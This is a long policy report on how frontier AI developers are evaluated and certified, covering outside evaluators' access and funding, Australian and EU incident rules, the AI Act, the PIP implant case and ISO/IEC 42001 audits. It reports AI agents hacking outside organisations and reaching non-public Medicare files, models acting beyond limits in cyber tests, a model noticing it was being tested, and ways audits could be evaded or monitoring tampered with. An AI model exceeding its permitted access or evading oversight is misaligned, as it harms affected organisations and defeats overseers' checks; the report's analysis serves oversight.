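In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with the Hugging Face investigators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact at the company. The three linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

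The two accounts could both be true. An employee who gave an evaluator information that the evaluator needed but OpenAI hadn't agreed to release could be both helping the investigation and breaking the rules. NDTV cites a person familiar with the evaluators' negotiations who says trade secrets are often relevant to a model's risks, so this conflict will probably recur. Whether OpenAI treated the three fairly depends on what they shared and what they were allowed to share, which their involvement in the investigation doesn't establish.

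The dismissals could make the evaluators' work harder even if they were justified. Employees who remember them may volunteer less information, particularly when an evaluator has to tell OpenAI about an unapproved approach. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says that in his last week he saw auditors bargaining over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

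Californian law offers these employees only partial protection. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act bars the largest developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The list doesn't include outside evaluators or foreign governments. An employee who told METR about a danger to Australians would therefore have a weaker defence than one who told a manager.

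### Six people and a donated budget

METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI, while each developer employs thousands. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. A team of six can examine a few questions well but can't follow everything a frontier developer does.

The difference in funding is even larger. In 2024 METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which gathers large donations for non-profits. The following spring, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round, more than 2,000 times as much. The free credits METR used in six days at OpenAI were worth more than 2% of METR's grant, so it would struggle to pay for many such investigations itself. Developers could therefore limit what METR examines by withholding credits, without refusing it access.

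In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But it is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that when Anthropic announced the payment, it said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fee, but it also runs a business with Anthropic that helps other companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's main model, and a damning evaluation would hurt that business.

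Developers can also try to buy evaluators. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, according to thezvi. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but a developer that can afford to buy its evaluator has influence that rules about fees don't address.

A pooled fund would help in the same way as a state agency collecting verifiers' fees, but developers could still refuse access to an evaluator they disliked.

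Outside evaluations also carry risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted beyond the intended limits in cyber tests by two outside partners. Such tests sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. As more organisations run them, more places need secure test environments, and a failure in one country could damage computers in another.

### The Medicare portal

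In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. In the meantime, METR's staff were inside OpenAI, and their report on Hugging Face came out on 26 August. Australia was unlikely to learn of the incident from that report, because the agreement excluded attacks on other targets and any wider pattern of incidents.

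Nobody seems to have had a clear legal duty to tell the Australian government promptly. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal information to report a serious breach of it. The country's critical infrastructure rules similarly require a system's operator to report a cyber incident. Both duties depend on the victim knowing about the intrusion. If personal information had been involved, the duty to report would have fallen on the Australian agency, not on the company whose agent got in. The agency couldn't have reported the intrusion because it hadn't noticed it.

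California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an incident in which an agent only read some files might not meet it. Even if the incident had qualified, the report would have gone to the California office, and the law doesn't require the state to share it with the Australian government. OpenAI has since promised in the Paris call to give early warning of problems, but Australia isn't among the six governments reported to have signed the call.

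The Australian government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. How much blame OpenAI deserves for the delay depends partly on when it discovered the intrusion, which an outside evaluator with a broad enough assignment could establish. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

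A review led by the prime minister's department made 18 recommendations, which the government published and accepted on 10 November. Piper Alderman describes three related to reporting. The government should consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misbehaviour by AI models and of cyber incidents involving agents. It should explore legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. It should also consider changing the criminal law to deal with serious misconduct. Australia's existing offence of accessing restricted data applies only if a person intended the access, and there might be no such person when an agent acted unprompted.

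The legislation announced the same day would require independent evaluations and rapid incident reports. Frontier companies operating in Australia would also have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. The Australian AI Safety Institute would give the new regulator technical help. The government hasn't said when the duties would begin, which companies they would cover or how soon incidents would have to be reported.

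How to protect companies that report is still undecided. A parliamentary committee wanted to limit how the government could use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that disclosed it. The announcement of the new regime doesn't mention this, although the government accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar. A developer that expects to be prosecuted will be slower to admit an intrusion that nobody else has noticed. But if the protection is too generous, a company could escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it. A reasonable compromise would protect the contents of a prompt report but let the government punish the underlying conduct using evidence it gathers elsewhere.

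### What Australia can get from someone else's contract

Foreign governments already benefit from agreements they had no part in. Officials in Canberra would have struggled to produce anything comparable to METR's report on Hugging Face, but they can read it. They can also read METR's findings on Anthropic, including any that Anthropic dislikes. For a government with few specialists, access to such work may be the most useful thing private evaluators offer.

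But the government learns only what the contract lets the evaluator publish, and it learns it at the same time as the public. Suppose the London evaluator is working at Heron's developer and finds that an agent has copied files from the Australian bank. Under terms like METR's at Anthropic, the evaluator could include the incident in its next report, but under terms like those of the Hugging Face investigation, the developer could remove it, and the evaluator might be able to say only that something important was missing. Neither arrangement, as reported, requires anyone to notify the Australian government. If the files were in a customer's account, an evaluator without access to customer data might never see the evidence.

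Because outside evaluators need the developer's consent, the developer also controls which questions they investigate. Australia might want to know whether Heron can get into its hospitals' computers, while the developer wants advice on a training run. The developer can end the arrangement too. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and a government that relied on their findings would have no right to an extension.

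Australia could change some of this by law. It could require any developer that offers models there to have a contract under which the evaluator must report incidents affecting Australia straight to the regulator, and the regulator can add questions. The evaluator could still be METR or the London non-profit. Developers would be warier of giving such an evaluator access, which is a good reason to make access compulsory.

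The condition would work only on companies that want to do business in Australia. An agent can reach the Medicare portal over the internet even if its developer has no Australian customers. If the developer does no business there, Australia would have to ask the developer's home government for help or hope that an evaluator had permission to publish.

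## The European Union's use of outside evaluators

The European Union already has a law of the kind Australia is planning. The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Heron's Californian developer must comply once it sells access to the hospital in Estonia, and it must appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. Under the Act, developers hire some outside evaluators to help meet their own duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can appoint others to examine a model on its behalf.

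### The duties on developers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must meet basic rules on documentation and copyright. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, but the developer can dispute this. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against cyberattacks. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

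The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also restrict or recall a model. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) names OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek among the companies the Commission will monitor. These threats work best against a company that earns a lot in Europe, because a developer with no European customers or assets could ignore a fine.

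### When a developer needs an outside evaluator

The Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models but lets them do the work themselves. The duty to bring in independent evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which outside experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code isn't legally binding. But developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act until formal technical standards are ready, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

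A developer that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter promises an independent external evaluation of each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The chapter names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Heron's developer would therefore normally need an outside evaluation of manipulation even if its own safety policy never mentioned it.

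The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and computing power. Access can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its internal activations, which goes beyond black-box testing. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. The developer can't store or analyse the test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train the model to pass the test.

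A developer can skip the outside evaluation of a risk in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a model that has already gone through the full process. This saves the developer from repeating the same tests after every small update, but the developer makes the comparison itself. The second is when the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

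Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a developer might use the second exception honestly, but it could also offer evaluators poor terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The developer has to justify the exception in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office was still working out what makes an evaluator suitable when the Code was almost a year old. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), it asked for experts to advise it on independence and qualifications.

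### Signatories and system cards

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Meta faces no penalty for refusing to sign. It still has to comply with the Act and show the AI Office how, but it could argue that its own tests are enough. The Commission can count a signature in a company's favour when it sets a fine. The duty to use an outside evaluator is therefore closer to a membership rule than to a law, but a developer can't escape the regulator by staying out, as it could with SAFA.

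System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, show some of what signatories do in practice. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 describes tests by SecureBio on biological weapons, by the security company Pattern Labs on hacking, and by METR and Apollo Research on autonomy and deception. These tests cover three of the Code's four risks, but the card has no comparable outside evaluation of the fourth, harmful manipulation. OpenAI may still have complied with the Code, because it could have claimed an exception in its unpublished report to the AI Office.

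Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an outside evaluation that produced almost nothing. Apollo Research received an early version in late January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo noticed that the model often remarked that it was being tested, decided that it would need much more time to design useful experiments, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic also had other outside testers. But Apollo had less than two weeks before release, well short of the 20 business days the Code gives as an example, and a model that recognises tests probably takes even longer to evaluate.

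### Evaluators that the Commission appoints

The developer chooses its evaluators under the Code, but the Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model (European Commission, *Article 92*). The AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's answers to its questions are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office. The Commission can demand access to the model, and developers that refuse can be fined.

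The European Commission settled the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lets it request the model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to change the model's internal state during a test. It can request all the access that the developer's employees have, and more. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The four evaluators at OpenAI negotiated for much less access, and they can't have the company fined for refusing.

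The regulation also covers experts' independence. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether it has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI would therefore count against it even in an evaluation of a Google model. METR takes no fees, but it has a formal agreement with Anthropic. The Commission only has to consider these links, so it could still appoint either organisation. Disqualifying every organisation with a recent contract would exclude most of those that know frontier models well.

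The European Commission can advertise for experts, keep a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The panel has 60 members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission wanted 80% of them to come from the EU or the four countries of the European Free Trade Association when it recruited them, which leaves few places for people from Britain. The London evaluator could apply for other appointments because the July regulation has no nationality requirement. However, an individual call for experts might add one.

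In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A private evaluator that found the same danger in Heron could at most publish its findings.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, monitoring and independent external evaluation. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

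In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both companies replied on 24 November.

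In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, so nobody knows yet how its rules on access and independence work in practice.

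Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the Act covers attacks that happen during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, say that this leaves Europeans unprotected, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

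The Act's text gives the Commission some support, because it requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission's argument is easier to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, a finished product that took part in the Hugging Face attack, than about a model that is never released. If the Commission loses this argument, developers could keep their most dangerous experiments out of the European system, including its outside evaluations.

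Access has also been slow. When Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it, while most European agencies had little contact with the company, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 only in September. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to long negotiations over the type of access, complicated by American restrictions on foreign users. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Both arrangements seem to have been voluntary, and for most of the Mythos negotiations the Commission had no power to fine Anthropic for refusing.

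The AI Office has about 125 staff, and only some of them can test models. Stein and colleagues thought such oversight would need hundreds. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it will probably still need private experts for a deep evaluation.

### Why private certifiers don't approve frontier models

European product law has relied on private certifiers for decades. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national government designates to check products such as pacemakers and lifts before they go on sale. Its certificate is valid throughout the EU.

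The AI Act has notified bodies assess some "high-risk" AI systems, under rules the EU is still phasing in. A company that makes facial recognition software has to use one if it hasn't fully followed the official technical standards. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the company checks its own compliance. If the AI is part of a product that already needs a notified body, such as many medical devices, that body examines the AI too.

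Suppose a German company builds Heron into a device that diagnoses skin cancer. A notified body would check whether the device is safe and accurate enough for that purpose. It would have no reason to find out whether Heron can help someone make a pathogen. Notified bodies check products with a defined purpose against detailed standards, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose and, so far, no such standards.

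The EU therefore put the Commission in charge of overseeing the models themselves. With so few developers, one central regulator is practical, and it stops a developer from shopping around for the most lenient notified body. But the Estonian hospital has no certificate to ask for. It has to trust that the AI Office is watching, and most of what the Office learns is confidential.

### The PIP breast implants

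The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. The company's notified body, the German certification firm TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went out of business.

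Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland there for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records, but that if they had evidence a product might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to do their job. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a patient can claim damages. Schmitt lost because the German courts saw no evidence that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In another PIP case in 2020, Germany's highest civil court accepted that a negligent notified body can, in principle, owe damages to patients.

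French courts went further, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, in a case that included women from Britain and other countries. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

A woman's chance of compensation could depend as much on where she had her operation as on what the certifier did. PIP's liability insurance covered only harm in France. A woman treated in Germany challenged that limit, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to her case. An insurance policy can cover harm in many countries, as supporters of compulsory AI insurance hope, but only if the law or the customer requires it.

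These rulings show that a private certifier can have legal duties to people in other countries who never hired it. But the women had to prove, years after the event, what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed, and their chances depended on which country's courts heard the case. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. An AI developer that knows the date and method of a test could prepare for it as PIP did, so the Code's ban on analysing evaluators' inputs addresses a similar problem.

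Evaluators under the Code probably owe the public less than TÜV Rheinland did. The German ruling relied on duties that the law imposes on notified bodies to protect patients, while the Code is voluntary and an evaluator's duties come mainly from its contract. If the London evaluator carelessly missed a flaw in Heron that later injured a patient in Estonia, the patient might have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which offers few precedents for such a claim. The EU has also shelved its plan for special rules on AI liability.

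Full liability would give evaluators a strong reason to be careful, but a single large claim could bankrupt a non-profit like METR. A better rule might hold evaluators liable only for ignoring clear evidence of danger, which is close to what the Court of Justice required of notified bodies. The rule could also require them to carry insurance against such claims.

### Whether other countries could use the results

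Much of what a European evaluation finds would be just as useful elsewhere. If Heron can help someone make a pathogen, that is as dangerous in Australia as in Estonia. Australia could pass a law requiring Heron's developer to hand over the report and outside evaluations it has already given to the AI Office. This would add little work for the developer, and Australia wouldn't need anyone's permission. The Act also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality agreement with it.

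*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, recommends that the EU develop a common approach with "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada and Japan. Shared evaluations would be a practical start, because these countries could pool scarce experts and still keep their own targets, as they would under regulatory markets.

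Australia would need to add some tests. The Act addresses systemic risks in the EU, so a European evaluator has no particular reason to check whether Heron can hack Australian hospitals or handles Aboriginal languages safely. Other countries would also have to trust the evaluators' competence, and accreditation could help with that. The United States may be the hardest to persuade. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and his administration is unlikely to treat a European finding against one of them as neutral.

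A country that relied on European evaluations would also face European delays. Britain's institute tested Mythos months before ENISA did, so the EU would have gained more from sharing Britain's results. But Bloomberg reports that neither received the next version, Mythos 5.1. Unlike Britain's institute, the Commission now has the legal power to demand access. If it used that power before a model's release, other governments would have a good reason to wait for its results.

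## Certificates that other countries accept

An Australian company that buys steel from a foreign mill usually relies on a certificate, and on a private system for checking the firms that issue certificates, rather than sending its own inspectors. AI companies have begun to use the same system, mainly through ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. This standard lets a company decide what fairness means in practice. Anthropic's certificate shows how the system works and how little a foreign buyer can learn from it about a model.

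### Following one certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how a company should organise its work on AI. The company must assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, check whether its procedures work, and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting the data used in development and giving outsiders a way to report problems. A company can leave out a control if it explains why.

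A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the written procedures. The company has to close any serious gap before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

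Anthropic hired Schellman, whose chief executive later criticised the White House accord for not defining who may audit. Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate on 13 January and called itself one of the first frontier developers to have one. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had announced its own in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body, in turn accredits Schellman. Accreditors judge certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to audits of all management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for audits of AI management, which IEC (2025), one of its two publishers, says should help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. The standard was still a draft in October 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*, and Schellman first certified Anthropic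 without it, before the final version came out. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the rules for certifiers.

Much of an accreditor's work is reading documents. India's accreditation board, NABCB, publishes the form it uses for this, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier lists its documents and fills in its part of a checklist, which now includes the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006. The board's assessors add their observations and a recommendation. Accreditors normally also watch a certifier carry out a real audit.

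Accreditors from other countries evaluate ANAB. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) organised these evaluations for certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) organised them for laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both on 1 January 2026, as its chair explains in a letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), hosted by the Australian accreditor NATA. Most members had moved to the new body by mid-April. Existing certificates remain valid, and the old federations' marks can be used until about 2029.

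Global ACI's members sign a mutual recognition arrangement. Hong Kong's accreditor, HKAS, explains in its *FAQ / Information* that its partners in the arrangement consider the certificates it endorses as technically valid as their own. In principle, an Estonian or Australian accreditor should therefore consider Schellman's certificate as valid as one from a local firm.

For AI, though, the recognition may be weaker. IAF's *Scopes* calls certificates "equally reliable" if the certifiers follow the same rules, and "equivalent" if the certified companies also meet the same standard. IAF's archived list puts ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, in the stronger "equivalent" category but doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001. *International Recognition*, the list published by the American accreditor ANAB, doesn't include it either. Anthropic's certificate therefore seems to have only the weaker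 kind of recognition. The stronger kind may be developing regionally, since Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation's *APAC MRA in Numbers 2025* (2026) includes AI management systems among its scopes.

Certifiers act as if they need more than one accreditation. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) announced in March that it was the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the American, British and Dutch accreditors. If recognition worked perfectly, one accreditation would be enough. BSI may have wanted the publicity, but it probably also has customers who prefer an accreditor they know.

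### What the auditor doesn't test

*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), written for the Standards Council of Canada, notes that the standard doesn't assess a single AI tool. The standard requires policies, roles and risk controls. Suppose Heron's developer has a rule that staff must test every new version for help with pathogens. The auditor can check that staff ran the tests, recorded the results and got the right manager's approval. But unlike a ship surveyor, who measures the thickness of the hull, the auditor doesn't have to repeat the tests or decide whether they were difficult enough.

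The certificate may also cover only part of a company. Amazon's certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Customers can learn something from it about how Amazon runs Bedrock, but not about how another company trained a model available there.

Anthropic called its certificate independent validation of a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". A hurried buyer could take that to mean Schellman had verified how Claude behaves. In 2026, well within the certificate's normal three-year term, Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations. A well-managed company can still make a serious mistake, so the incident doesn't prove that Schellman did a poor audit, but it does mean the Australian bank couldn't have used the certificate to predict such an incident.

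The certificate is still useful to the bank. A company that has never decided who may approve a release is unlikely to handle a dangerous model well. An auditor doesn't need to see any weights to find out whether a company has decided this, so export controls and trade secrets are much less of an obstacle to this kind of audit.

### What trade law asks of governments

The arrangement binds accreditors but not governments, so a government that wants to rely on it has to write it into its own rules. Global ACI offers a model clause for this, which requires a certificate from a body whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". Australia could copy the clause into its planned law, but would still have to name a standard.

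The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also forbids governments from making mandatory product rules that restrict trade more than a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security, requires. If a relevant international standard exists, governments must base their rules on it unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for that aim. They must accept test results and certificates from other members "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Accreditation can help show that the foreign body is competent.

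So Australia could refuse an American certificate for Heron if it had good reason to doubt the audit. Mutual recognition agreements would remove much of that discretion, but the agreement only encourages members to negotiate them. Australia and the EU have had one since 1999 for products such as machinery, but it wasn't designed for frontier models.

The duty to use international standards could work against strict oversight. If ISO/IEC 42001 were the only relevant standard, a developer's home government might complain that a tougher Australian test was an unnecessary barrier to trade. Australia would have a good answer, since a standard for management processes is an ineffective way to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen. But it would have a stronger case if there were an international standard for testing models.

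It is also unclear how much of this applies to Heron, because the agreement covers goods. A diagnostic device with Heron inside is a good, but access to Heron over the internet looks more like a service, and WTO members have never settled how to classify software delivered online. Under the WTO's services agreement, a government may recognise foreign certificates but does not have to. If it recognises one country's certificates, it must give other countries a chance to show that theirs deserve the same treatment.

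### Four levels of assurance

In their proposal, Brundage and colleagues try to describe the audits that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, published it when he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, where two of the proposal's authors work.

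The paper has four AI Assurance Levels, and auditors need more access at each higher level. It describes its own cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
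| 2: moderate | Several months; some access to model internals; test logs, records of computing use, and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
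| 4: very high | Continuous; inspection of chips and buildings; logs that reveal tampering; several separate audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the London evaluator could report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that Heron can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, it could add that it had repeated some of the developer's own tests and that the developer had followed its release rules. At level 3, auditors might establish that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. At level 4, that conclusion would hold even if the company had spent heavily on deceiving the auditors.

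Accurate findings from a low-level audit can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, the evaluator might test the public version of Heron while the developer's staff use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. A week after the audit, the developer might connect Heron to new software tools that make it more dangerous. An agent might combine several of Heron's harmless answers into a harmful plan. Strong security around the public service is little help if thieves can copy the weights from the computers used for training.

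An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has nearly the opposite weakness, because it examines the organisation but does not test the model. The bank would learn more from both than from either alone, though at level 1 it would still have to trust much of what the developer says.

In January 2026 the best existing practice was at level 1. Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be feasible by the middle of the year and recommended it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's agreement with Anthropic has some of level 2's features, including long engagement and broad access to internal information. However, METR can't see how the models are designed, and level 2 also requires auditors to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. As of early December, nobody appears to have published an audit that meets all of level 2's conditions.

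The delay arises because auditors lack agreed methods and developers lack protections that would make them comfortable sharing their secrets. Money doesn't explain it, since even several million dollars a year is a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. The paper suggested that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

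### What "treaty-grade" would need

Brundage and colleagues describe level 4 as "treaty-grade" because a government could rely on it to check a rival. Their main example is an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety. Each side would assume the other might hide a training run or secretly remove a model's safeguards.

The auditors would need continuous records of what every relevant chip was doing, in a form that reveals any alteration. They would also take some chips apart to look for tampering, visit data centres at short notice and interview staff. Several teams would work separately, with no shared tools or suppliers, so that one corrupt or mistaken team couldn't mislead everyone. Employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. Other specialists would try to defeat the checks before the company could.

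Private auditors couldn't do this alone. Brundage and colleagues expect that governments would have to supply legitimacy, enforcement and access to secret information, and that the audit teams might need security clearances and members from several countries. Given its export order in June, the United States would have to change its policy considerably before letting a Chinese representative inspect the chips that run Heron. A treaty could require such access, but the two governments would first have to agree to one.

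A lower level might be enough for less suspicious countries. Estonia and Australia have no particular reason to think that Heron's developer is running a secret military project. They mainly want to know whether someone competent has tested the model and whether the company follows its own rules, which a good level 2 audit could establish. Certificates for such audits could use the existing accreditation system if someone wrote a standard precise enough for accreditors to use.

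### BSI's schemes of October 2026

Certification firms are already selling checks on AI products as well as on companies. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three such checks that BSI announced on 14 October. One covers high-risk biometric systems, such as software that recognises people's faces at a distance. It follows the EU's procedure for these systems, but BSI isn't yet a notified body, so it can only help companies prepare for the official assessment.

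Another scheme tests finished applications built on large language models, the type of model behind chatbots. If the Estonian hospital used Heron to answer patients' questions, BSI could test whether the answers were correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of abuse. It would test the hospital's whole chatbot, including its instructions, data and safeguards. This would examine a model's behaviour much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, and it would give the hospital useful evidence. But it would provide little evidence about whether someone else could use Heron to attack a power station.

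Under the remaining scheme, BSI examines how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product or model. A successful company gets a certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust. BSI bases the assessment on a framework from the American standards agency NIST and on ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard. Both documents give guidance rather than requirements that a company can meet or fail, so BSI has to decide how much risk management is enough. Another certifier could use the same two documents and be far more lenient.

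BSI doesn't claim that the voluntary schemes replace regulatory approval. The schemes could raise standards among companies that build on frontier models, especially if buyers read the reports. None of the three is a full evaluation of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. Australia would still have most of its questions even if Heron's chatbot got a perfect score.

### Private standards as a second-best solution

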